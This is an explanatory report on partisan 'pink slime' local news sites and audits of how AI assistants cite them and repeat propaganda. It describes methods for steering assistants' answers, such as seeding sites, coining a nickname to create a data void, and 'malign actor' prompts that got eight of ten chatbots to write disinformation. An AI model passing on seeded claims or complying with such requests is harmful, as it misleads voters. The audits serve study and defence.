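Metric Media's growth prompted imitators on the left. Columbia Journalism Review names three: Courier Newsroom, which the liberal group ACRONYM originally funded without disclosing its own donors; the American Independent network; and the Main Street Sentinel, a site of unclear origin that began spending heavily in 2022.

The American Independent network resembles Metric Media in some ways. In April 2022 five sites appeared in battleground states with stories about Pennsylvania's best summer lakes and a Michigan natural history museum. NewsGuard's *Just in time for the midterms* linked them to The American Independent, which the Democratic operative David Brock founded, and concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to get people to vote Democratic. The sites also printed newspapers and bought Facebook advertisements. The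 Center for Health Journalism's *The liberal versions of the pink slime press* (2023) found the network's news rather old. On March 30, 2023, the Wisconsin site was running a story dated March 16.

Courier is harder to classify because it employs reporters. Columbia Journalism Review distinguishes pink slime from what it calls partisan newsrooms. It says pink-slime networks publish algorithmic stories, conceal their funding and are careless about bylines and mastheads. Partisan newsrooms typically have ties to the places they cover, and some do solid original reporting. Courier is closer to a partisan newsroom. NewsGuard instead groups together sites that present themselves as neutral local news while having partisan backing, even if they employ reporters.

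People on both sides of politics find the boundary hard to draw. A critic of the left-leaning sites told the Washington Examiner that they range from "outright talking points to ideological journalism". The Examiner's *‘Local independent’ pro-redistricting outlet in Virginia is owned by Democrats* gives States Newsroom as an example, because it once belonged to a larger group with undisclosed donors. However, a States Newsroom site republished Legum's exposure of One Nation's fake outlets.

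The American Independent's defenders say it is responding to the loss of newspapers. When the group launched a Nebraska paper before an election, a liberal commentator involved said in *Out of the blue*, an article by the local nonprofit newsroom Flatwater Free Press, that the group's publications counter "insidious fake news" that has spread as print declined. Sadeghi, the NewsGuard editor, replied in the same article that they add to the problem by making reputable sources harder to recognise. Another defence is that American newspapers have often been aligned with a party. But one of the Center for Health Journalism's interviewees pointed out that the older papers kept most of their slant on the opinion pages, carried wire-service news and did their own reporting.

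For an assistant, two facts about a site matter more than its label: whether its staff gathered the information and whether it says openly who pays for it. The first affects whether a claim is likely to be true, and the second affects what the assistant should tell the reader. A Courier reporter who attended the landfill meeting would be a useful witness, but the answer should still mention Courier's politics. Blocking every partisan site would exclude that reporter, perhaps the only witness in a thinly covered county, but accepting every site with a named reporter would let a funder's selection of stories pass as neutral coverage.

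### Automated sites and revived newspapers

Some lookalikes have no evident political purpose. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported in January 2025 that one man was running Good Daily, a set of newsletters for hundreds of American towns, using software that selected and summarised other outlets' stories. A subscriber could easily have thought that someone local produced their town's edition. The summaries may often have been accurate, but an operation like this has little to offer in a news desert, where there are few local stories to summarise.

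A fake local news site is more deceptive when it uses the name of a real newspaper that has closed. The Ashland Daily Tidings, in southern Oregon, closed in 2023. In 2024, Oregon Public Broadcasting found that strangers had taken over the paper's website and were filling it with what appeared to be AI-generated articles, under the names of real journalists who had not written them.

Several signs of a trustworthy source are misleading in such a case. The web address is old, other sites may still have links to it from when the newspaper was operating, and a model may have learned from its training data that the Tidings was a genuine local paper. Schuster found that models prefer newspapers, and that preference could then help the impostor. An investigator would look for a change in the registration record, compare the staff list with an archived copy from before the closure, and telephone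 the people named. An assistant could do the first two, but the text it gets from a search gives it no particular reason to try.

### How many sites there are

In June 2024 NewsGuard counted 1,265 pink-slime sites, including those in the American networks and others linked to a Russian disinformation operative. An earlier NewsGuard estimate, which the Center for Health Journalism cites, was 1,202. The 2024 count predates One Nation's six sites and The Alaska Independent.

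NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) compared its total of 1,265 sites with the number of daily newspapers and concluded that a website purporting to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) puts the number of dailies in 2023 at 1,213. That conclusion holds only if dailies are the only real local news outlets, but most American newspapers are weeklies. If the comparison included all the outlets in Medill's 2025 database, the 1,265 sites would make up about 14% of the combined total. Even this lower figure doesn't measure the chance of encountering a fake site, because it counts a dormant page and a busy newspaper's website equally.

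The count also depends heavily on one owner. In 2022 the Tow Center counted more than 1,200 sites in Metric Media's network, close to NewsGuard's total for all owners. The two organisations must have counted somewhat differently, because NewsGuard's figure also covers left-leaning and Russian-linked sites, but Metric Media probably accounts for most of it. If its owners registered another 300 domain names and filled them from the same database, the national total would rise by almost a quarter with no new source of information. The total would also fall if they let 300 names lapse, but that would not mean much had improved.

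### Few readers, but possibly a wider reach

Moore, Dahlke, Bengani and Hancock examined records of Americans' web browsing around the 2020 election and found that only a small minority had visited any pink-slime site. This fits the later finding by Greene and colleagues that residents of news deserts do not visit noticeably more low-quality sites than other people.

The networks' own figures are much larger. American Independent Media has claimed to reach 140 million people across all platforms, which would be about two in five Americans. A number that large must come from a loose definition of reach, probably one that includes people who scrolled past a post. Browsing records, however, miss mailed newspapers and headlines that people see on Facebook without clicking. The true audience is likely to be larger than the audience measured in browsing data and far smaller than the publisher claims.

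One Nation had to pay to attract readers, and spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Meta advertisements for its six sites, most of it from June 2026 onwards. That was less than 0.4% of the $70 million or more it gave the Senate Leadership Fund, the Senate Republicans' main PAC, during the same election cycle. Peltola won the Alaska seat in November, PBS reported, but the result does not show whether either Alaska site changed any votes.

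Search-augmented assistants could bring such sites' content to people who would never have noticed a headline, clicked it and kept reading, because an assistant only has to find a page that matches the question. Suppose that only fifty people have ever opened a page about a school bond, and that 1,000 residents later ask an assistant about the bond. If the assistant draws on the page in 30% of its answers, 300 people receive some of its contents, six times the number who had opened it. Most of them will never visit the site. The 30% is close to the overall rate for Guerra and colleagues' fabricated pages, which had no established readership.

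Low readership may still make pink-slime sites rank lower in search results, at least where other pages compete with them. Pages that few people read tend to attract few links, and search engines commonly treat links as a sign of quality. The effect on the public also depends on how many people use chatbots for news. Novaknown cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 13% of American adults said they did. In September, NewsGuard found that chatbots cited partisan lookalikes in nearly half of their answers to a set of election questions, so low readership has evidently not kept the sites out of answers altogether.

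### News deserts or contested elections?

Most of the evidence suggests that partisan owners build these sites mainly to win elections. If they mainly wanted to exploit the absence of newspapers, they would target the counties with the fewest newspapers rather than places where the vote is close. Axios found that 45% of the sites on NewsGuard's 2024 list targeted places in swing states. The seven states contested in that year's presidential campaign hold about 18% of the population, so on that definition the sites were two and a half times as common there as population alone would predict. Adding Ohio and Florida, also among the most targeted states, raises the population share to nearly 29%, and the sites are still over-represented.

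The newer networks fit the same pattern. One Nation chose six states with important Senate races. The American Independent's outlets were mostly in Michigan, Arizona, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida, and its Nebraska paper also arrived ahead of an election. The group did aim at people with little contact with newspapers in Nebraska, sending its print edition to readers "less likely to subscribe", but those people may live in a city with a good daily newspaper.

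Illinois fits the electoral explanation poorly. It tops Axios' list of the most targeted states, although presidential candidates seldom compete for it. It also lost more newspapers than any other state in Medill's 2026 count, but the pink-slime sites were there at least two years earlier, so those closures cannot have attracted them. If any of the sites cover the five southern counties that lost nearly all their journalism, they now have little local competition there.

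A place can also have both contested elections and missing newspapers. Georgia is a swing state and the home of One Nation's Peach State Post, and five million of its residents live in counties with one local news outlet or none. A statewide site like the Post can reach all of those counties, but it is most likely to appear in answers about the Senate race, which reporters across the state were covering. A resident who asks about a county landfill is more likely to see one of the town or county sites run by Metric Media, a network that has published in all fifty states.

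State totals cannot show whether those local sites are concentrated in news deserts. Researchers could check by matching the place each site claims to cover with Medill's county list, then comparing deserts with other counties of similar population and election margins. They would also have to read the sites to see how much political news each one publishes. According to the Flatwater Free Press, Metric Media runs ten in Nebraska and rarely adds political news to most of them.

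## Audits of how often assistants cite partisan and fake news sites

Hardly anyone visits pink-slime sites, but an assistant can still retrieve their pages. To measure how often this happens, researchers audit assistants that the public uses by asking them a fixed set of questions and coding the answers. The published rates range from a few percent to three-quarters. Much of that spread comes from which questions the researchers asked and whether they counted citations or false statements.

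### Partisan sites in answers about the midterms

NewsGuard ran the most direct test of American pink-slime sites, which are partisan sites made to look like local news outlets. Two of its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions based on the sites' recent coverage of midterm candidates and issues. Seven assistants gave 168 answers, of which 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. In 7.7% of answers, pink-slime sites were the only sources cited in the text, although the list at the end included others. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a source was partisan.

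| Assistant | Answers citing a pink-slime site | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% | 51–85% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% | 31–69% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% | 24–61% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% | 21–57% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 15–49% |

The counts follow from the published percentages, which are all multiples of 1/24. The Wilson intervals give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with so few answers. On questions like these, ChatGPT's true rate could be from about 50% to 85%. Its interval does not quite overlap Grok's, but these are the highest and lowest of seven results, and the extremes of any seven results will differ somewhat by chance. A chi-squared test across all the assistants gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weak evidence that they differ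 at all. If they all answered the same 24 questions, as seems likely, a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive.

The overall rate is also less certain because the assistants were asked the same questions. If the 168 answers were independent, the confidence interval around 48.2% would be about 41 to 56%. If the assistants mostly cite pink slime on the same questions, the effective sample size is closer to 24, and the interval widens to about 30 to 67%.

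The larger difficulty is that NewsGuard based its questions on stories the sites had published, so every question had a matching pink-slime page somewhere on the web. A voter who asks when the polls close may be asking something that no such page covers. If, hypothetically, 5% of voters' election questions touched on something these sites had recently covered, and assistants cited a site in 48% of those cases and in no others, only 2.4% of all election answers would contain such a citation. The audit does show that when a lookalike site has a relevant page, assistants cite it about half the time.

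The rate also depends on how many sources an assistant cites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity six. Only about 2% of the GPT-5 sources that had a credibility rating scored low, yet 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. NewsGuard also counted answers with at least one bad citation. If each cited page had a 6% chance of being pink slime, an answer with 20 citations would include at least one such page 71% of the time, and an answer with six would do so 31% of the time. Long source lists may therefore partly explain ChatGPT's poor result. But Perplexity had the joint second-worst result, so they can't be the whole explanation if it still cites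 as few sources as it did in 2025.

Low-credibility sites were rare in every topic that Vykopal and colleagues tested. For three of the four assistants, claims the researchers classed as local drew the smallest share of credible sources of any topic, between 66% and 79%. Even there, low-credibility sites made up no more than 2.5% of sources. But the researchers relied mainly on a database that rates about 8,000 web domains, and they excluded unrated sites. A lookalike site that opened a few months before an election could easily have no rating, and so would not count against the assistant. NewsGuard avoided this problem by starting with a list of known pink-slime sites, though it would have missed any that were not on the list.

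The disclosure result depends less on how typical the questions were. Eighty-one answers cited a pink-slime site, and at most one told the reader about the site's politics. Even allowing for the small sample, the disclosure rate on such questions is below about 7%. A reader might see a link to The Alaska Independent, for instance, with no sign that a progressive publisher owns it.

Assistants cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard suggests that this gap reflects how often the sites post more than any political bias in the assistants, since the left-leaning sites published far more. That is plausible, because a site with 200 stories about a race gives a search engine more pages that might match a question. But every question already had a matching story, so the left-leaning sites may also have had better-indexed domains, or more of the names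 and figures that help search engines find a page. Comparing sites that publish at similar rates would help separate these explanations.

An answer that cites a partisan page can still be accurate. The page may have its facts right, as with The Alaska Navigator's fentanyl story, and the answer may also cite an official record. NewsGuard's headline figure covers only citations, so it doesn't show how many of the 81 answers misled anyone. The 13 answers that cited only pink slime in their text are a bigger concern because a one-sided account is more likely to go unchallenged there, though even those may have been accurate.

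The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which a company called Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. Grok cited pink slime sites least often in NewsGuard's audit, so an assistant that avoids these sites is not necessarily more accurate. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That number is hard to interpret because an answer with one questionable source counts the same as one that gets a candidate's record wrong.

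NewsGuard stands to gain commercially if people distrust other companies' assistants. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, as Novaknown points out, and it has launched its own chatbot, which draws only on news sites NewsGuard considers reliable. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the audit. A citation is fairly easy to verify, so any bias would more likely enter through the choice of questions and the decision about which sites to call pink slime. People disagree about which sites deserve that label, as the dispute over States Newsroom shows.

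### One man's election guide

In October 2026, Washington Post reporters Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief when answering questions about the election. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the Ballot Brief as a reference site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

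The Ballot Brief is a national reference site, not an imitation newspaper, so these figures can't be added to NewsGuard's. They are more worrying in one respect, because a single operator got one site into three-quarters of Copilot's election answers, while NewsGuard found pages from 12 sites in answers to questions about those sites' own stories. The US midterms were also among the most heavily reported subjects of the year. But reporters write mostly about the big races, and few answer voters' routine questions about the rest of the ballot. A site that covers every contest in a uniform format may face little competition on most of them.

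Even accurate audit results go out of date quickly, as Claude's change between rounds shows. An assistant can start citing a site within weeks without any announcement from its developer, perhaps because the site has risen in a search index.

### Fake local papers from Moscow

Earlier audits dealt with Russian propaganda and mostly measured false statements instead of citations. John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow, created a network of 167 websites that posed as local news outlets. Some used the names of real newspapers from the last century, such as "The Houston Post" and "The Arizona Observer". *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, on 19 false stories from the network.

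NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways: a neutral question about the facts, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a "malign actor" prompt that openly requested disinformation. That made 57 prompts for each chatbot, or 570 in all. The chatbots stated the falsehood as fact in 152 answers and repeated it with a disclaimer in another 29. Together these are 31.75% of all answers, which is the source of the widely quoted "one third". The chatbots debunked the story in 245 answers and gave no substantive response in the remaining 144.

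A third of the prompts asked for propaganda, so the combined rate is a poor measure of what an ordinary reader would have seen. In one test, NewsGuard told the chatbots that they worked for a site called the San Francisco Chronicle and asked for a headline and summary about a Ukrainian "troll factory". Eight of the ten complied, which shows a failure to refuse rather than a search result deceiving a reader. The published totals don't separate the three kinds of prompt, but Sadeghi gives examples of chatbots repeating false claims in response to neutral questions. Several told users that a Secret Service agent named Greg Robertson had found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home, and cited the network's fake papers in Flagstaff and Houston. The Secret Service had no record of an employee by that name. One chatbot said that another site in the network, ChicagoChron.com, had "a reputation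 for accuracy".

The examples also suggest that chatbots do better when more credible material about a claim exists. When NewsGuard asked whether President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought two superyachts with Western aid, a story that fact-checkers had already examined, nearly all the chatbots refuted it. They did worse on a story about the murder of an Egyptian journalist who appears never to have existed. Several cited ClearStory.news, a site that the New York Times, Wired and others had already exposed as part of a Russian operation. An article exposing a website may not mention the story a user asks about, so a search for the story can miss the article. To find it, an assistant would have to run another search on the site itself.

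These chatbots are long out of date, and some of them probably could not search the web as current assistants do. Later NewsGuard audits did not show steady improvement. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. The Dougan test, only two months before the 2024 audit, produced a rate of nearly 32%, but the two tests used different claims, which may explain much of the gap. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that models in the 2025 audit still sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

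### The Pravda network and a disputed third

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Sadeghi put the network at about 150 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, cites a French government agency's count of more than 190 sites and an estimate that they published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read these sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to "groom" AI models by publishing so much that its claims would end up in their training data or in the search indexes they use.

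In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and had mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. On April 22, 2025, they ran their own test on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five prompts from NewsGuard and wrote eight more, three about widely debunked claims and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. They entered all 13 prompts in four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and another four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

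Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini did so most often, at 13.5%. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. The other 30 disputed the claim or left it open, but even in this more reassuring study, just one of them explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

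NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malign prompts as tests of models where the stakes are highest. It also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different results, partly because reliable reporting on the claims has appeared by then and the models have begun to cite it. This is a reasonable explanation for a gap between a test in March and one in late April. It also gives considerable support to critics of the audits, since it implies that chatbots repeat a false claim largely because nobody has yet published a good rebuttal.

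The two studies disagree less than their figures of 33% and 5% suggest. NewsGuard's 33% comes from prompts meant to be difficult, while the 5% comes from a test that included easier prompts and did not count a response as a failure if it flagged the claim. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Kremlin propaganda. That rate is probably lower than both, because few people ask about subjects such as laboratories in Armenia.

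Assistants did fairly well in a more recent test, debunking false claims about three-quarters of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

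NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison that most audits lack. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search results failed to challenge false stories more often than chatbots did, and the AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

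Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and said that some of the responses had already been updated. Microsoft's Bing stopped generating summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company. Anyone who repeated the test with those queries would therefore find an improvement, even if Bing had not improved on other questions.

One ChatGPT answer included a note that figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Assistants can evidently disclose a source's allegiance, but they almost never do so for American partisan sites. One likely reason is that journalists and researchers have written about Chinese state media for decades, so the models' training data includes that coverage. The reporting on who owned the Alaska sites was only weeks old when NewsGuard ran its audit.

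### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results point to data voids rather than successful grooming. If Pravda had groomed the models, they reason, its sites should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions about Russia's claims. Instead, chatbots cited the network only where reputable outlets had published little. None of the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited Pravda, while NewsGuard's narrow prompts produced 14 citations in 160 answers and the prompts modelled on obscure Pravda stories produced 20 in 160.

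The evidence for this pattern is weaker than one would expect from 416 answers. Copilot supplied almost all of the citations, so the result may largely reflect how one product searched the web in April 2025. Each chatbot also received every prompt eight times and usually responded in the same way, so Copilot's 34 citations are equivalent to roughly four or five prompts that reliably led to Pravda. If four of the 13 prompts did so purely by chance, all four would be among the ten narrow prompts 29% of the time. The researchers' regression finds a statistically significant association with obscure prompts, but it overstates the evidence unless it allows for near-identical repeats. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

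Even a larger study with this design could not fully separate the two explanations. The results do count against grooming through training data, which might well spread a claim across many kinds of question. But someone who plants pages for a search engine to find would expect them to surface exactly where no other pages compete with them. The same citation can therefore result from both seeding, which put the page there, and a void, which left it without competition.

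Alyukov and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if Pravda were trying to exploit voids, it would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. This is reasonable evidence that nobody at Pravda picks out individual voids, but weaker evidence that nobody intends to fill them, because publishing 10,000 articles a day is an easy way to fill some voids without knowing where they are. An article in Lawfare argues instead that state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Pravda's output alone does not show whether it intends to fill voids, since a network that only wanted to please its funders might publish just as much.

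In other cases the intention is documented. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), from a think tank that favours a less interventionist US foreign policy, describes websites that Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, built under a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government. Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. Parscale's initial agreement promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract shows what the client paid for, but not how often chatbots used the sites. There is evidence of both intent and use for the Ballot Brief, since its owner set out to influence chatbots and the Post found it in many of their answers.

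Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can also create a void deliberately. One way is to invent a term, as Guerra and colleagues did with "algorithmic sanctuary zones" and other phrases that honest publishers had no reason to use. In local politics, a campaign could nickname a school bond "the Oak Street bailout", promote the name on Facebook, and wait for residents to ask an assistant about it. Even if the county newspaper covered the bond every week under its proper name, an assistant that didn't connect the two names would find only the campaign's site.

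Another method is to make up an event. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Many reporters were covering the race, but they could not have written about the accusation before somebody invented it, so at first there was little other coverage for the tools to draw on. Journalists may respond to a made-up story within hours in a big Senate race, but they may never respond to one about a county commissioner in a place with no newspaper.

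A scarcity of other sources does not explain every citation of pink slime, partisan sites that look like local news outlets. Of the 81 answers in NewsGuard's midterm audit that cited such sites, 68 also cited another kind of source in the text, so the assistants had alternatives in those cases. But scarcity does seem to affect accuracy. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

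Alyukov and colleagues argue that a chatbot passes on disinformation only when the user asks a highly specific question, reputable outlets have covered the topic poorly, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. This combination is rare for world news. In a county without a newspaper, almost any question about the county board, such as one about the landfill, meets the first two conditions. Whether the answer is false then depends on whether anyone has published false information on the topic and on how the assistant treats the only page it finds.

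## Audits of ordinary local questions: accuracy and choice of sources

Audits of propaganda test assistants on stories that somebody wanted people to believe. Most local questions are about routine matters that nobody has planted pages about, such as when a zoning hearing starts, who is running for county assessor or why a bridge is shut. Assistants could still do worse on these questions where reporting is scarce, because less has been written about them.

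Researchers could test directly whether assistants are less accurate about news deserts by asking the same questions about deserts and about similar counties that still have a newspaper. They could pair counties by population, income and broadband access, put ten questions about each to an assistant, and get the right answers from the county clerks. If assistants are right 80% of the time in covered counties and 70% in deserts, 290 independent answers from each group would be enough to detect the gap four times in five. But answers about the same county tend to be right or wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the researchers would need about 55 counties in each group, well below the 238 deserts Medill lists.

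The expensive part of auditing answers to local questions in a news desert is compiling the correct answers to check them against. Tests of local knowledge usually take both their questions and their answers from news articles, and a news desert has few or none. A benchmark of county knowledge, a study of news searches in Latin America and several tests of election information each provide part of the evidence needed for a comparison, but none compares news deserts with other counties.

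### County facts, with and without search

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these, 6,120 came from official statistics, such as a county's median household income, 4,000 from local Reddit forums, and 4,662 from local news articles published in 2020 and 2021. One example question, close to what a resident might ask, is which consulting firm a city hired to evaluate its zoning.

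The statistical questions cover equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural counties. Of the 8,662 questions from Reddit and the news, 55% concern urban counties and only 1,753, about one in five, concern rural ones. The news questions also include only counties that at least one of 313 local outlets had written about. The benchmark therefore covers many small places but provides little evidence about places where nobody was reporting.

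Gao and colleagues ran two of the models both with and without web search.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-numerical questions right | 47.0% | 35.6% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Non-numerical questions answered | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Numerical questions right | 6.2% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness, non-numerical questions | 0.29 | 0.37 | −0.09 | 0.21 |

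Search lowered GPT-4.1's score on the non-numerical questions by 11.4 points and raised Gemini's by 4.3. The paper's abstract gives Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but that figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

Gao and colleagues think GPT-4.1 did a poor job of integrating what it retrieved. The test's limit of 256 tokens per answer, perhaps 200 words, may also have cut off some longer answers. Both models became more likely to leave questions unanswered. After searching, Gemini left about 8% of the non-numerical questions unanswered and got 62% of the rest right.

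The table's last row shows the correlation between Gemini's stated confidence and whether its answers were right. The correlation was close to zero without search and positive but weak with search. Even a strong correlation would not establish good calibration, because it only shows whether more confident answers are right more often.

The numerical results are harder to attribute to the loss of newspapers, because the Census Bureau publishes a median household income for every county. No model got more than 15.5% of the numerical questions right, even though an answer passed if it came within 2% of the official figure. These models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do much better at looking up a published number. But because assistants can fail even when the data is published, researchers who run the matched comparison have to check whether a good page existed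 before attributing a failure on a desert county to scarcity.

### Whose reporting an answer uses

An assistant can also answer correctly while relying mostly on sources from outside the area. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, wrote a question about each of 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries. They sent the questions to three search engines and four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar), varying the question's language and the user's apparent location.

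For a person in the country who wrote in the local language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for all four models, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 11.6 for Perplexity. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers could see everything that most of the models retrieved but only the links that GPT-4o-mini cited.

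Differences between countries were more striking. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than 50% domestic news on every system, and the domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain. This roughly fits the theory of scarce sources, in which places that publish less online contribute less to answers about themselves. But these results are only indirect evidence about a county without a newspaper. Kerche and colleagues counted a São Paulo daily as domestic for an event anywhere in Brazil, and they dropped events with fewer than five mentions in their news database, which would exclude most county board votes.

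The study also measured how heavily each system relied on the same outlets, using the chance that two outlets, each picked at random from a different answer, would be the same. A chance of 1 in 50 is what a system would have if it drew evenly on 50 outlets. By this measure, every model drew on fewer outlets than the search engines did when the question was in English and the events were in one country. In local languages the results were mixed, and Grok drew on more outlets than the search engines did.

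*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a Canadian study, examined whether readers can tell whose reporting they are getting. In February 2026, it tested the cheaper models of four companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. With web search on, the models answered questions about the subjects of 140 recent articles from seven outlets, most of them national. Of the 560 answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Even fewer, between 1% and 16%, named the outlet that had published the article. When the question mentioned the outlet and asked for citations, the rates rose to between 74% and 97%.

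Bridgman and Owen found that paywalls made little difference. Answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. They think the models usually found the same story free elsewhere, because several outlets had covered it or a wire service had distributed it. If so, paywalls may matter more in small places. If a county weekly is the only outlet to report on a landfill vote and it paywalls the story, there is no free version to find, and the assistant may have to use the landfill operator's press release. This will not happen every time, since some models did cite paywalled pages directly.

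The audit's better-known figure of 2,267 stories comes from a separate test with search switched off, which measured what the models had learned in training. The models hardly ever named or recommended regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver. The Montreal Gazette got four of about 7,600 mentions, while CBC News got 2,210. Bridgman and Owen took all the stories from national outlets, so regional papers were less likely to come up, and the test doesn't measure how models treat regional news.

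This test shows what can happen when an assistant doesn't search. A water main broke in Calgary in June 2024, after GPT-5-mini's training data ended. Asked about it, the model described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains. It gave substantive responses about 72% of the stories that were too recent for it to know, and most of those responses were inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 7% and declined to answer the rest. Bridgman and Owen used Claude throughout their research, including to help code the responses, so it would help the comparison if a second team coded them too.

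### Why broad studies find few bad sources

NewsGuard found partisan lookalikes in nearly half of the answers to its midterm questions, but broader studies find that assistants rarely cite disreputable news sites. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 366,000 citations from people's conversations with 12 search models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and few of those outlets had low credibility ratings.

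The two results are compatible, mainly because NewsGuard matched its questions to stories on partisan sites, while the users in Yang's study lived in many countries and asked about whatever they liked, including software and sport. For example, a question about laptops from a reader in Manila would not bring up The Alaska Navigator as a source.

Yang also identified news outlets from existing lists, so he could have missed new lookalike sites, as could the study by Vykopal and colleagues. Of the outlets he identified, 28% had no quality rating, and these received about 19% of the news citations, or some 6,300. Small and new local sites, honest or not, seem especially likely to be unrated. His figures are reassuring about the typical citation but give little information about what is typical in a county with no newspaper.

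The news citations were also concentrated. Yang found citations to 1,795 news outlets worldwide, while Medill counts about 8,000 in the United States alone. Even allowing for local outlets that his lists missed, most American local newsrooms probably received no citations in the dataset.

Users' choices gave the companies little reason to change which news sources they cite. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, the choice was not significantly associated with the quality or political leaning of the news sources. Most users presumably judged the answer without checking who published its sources.

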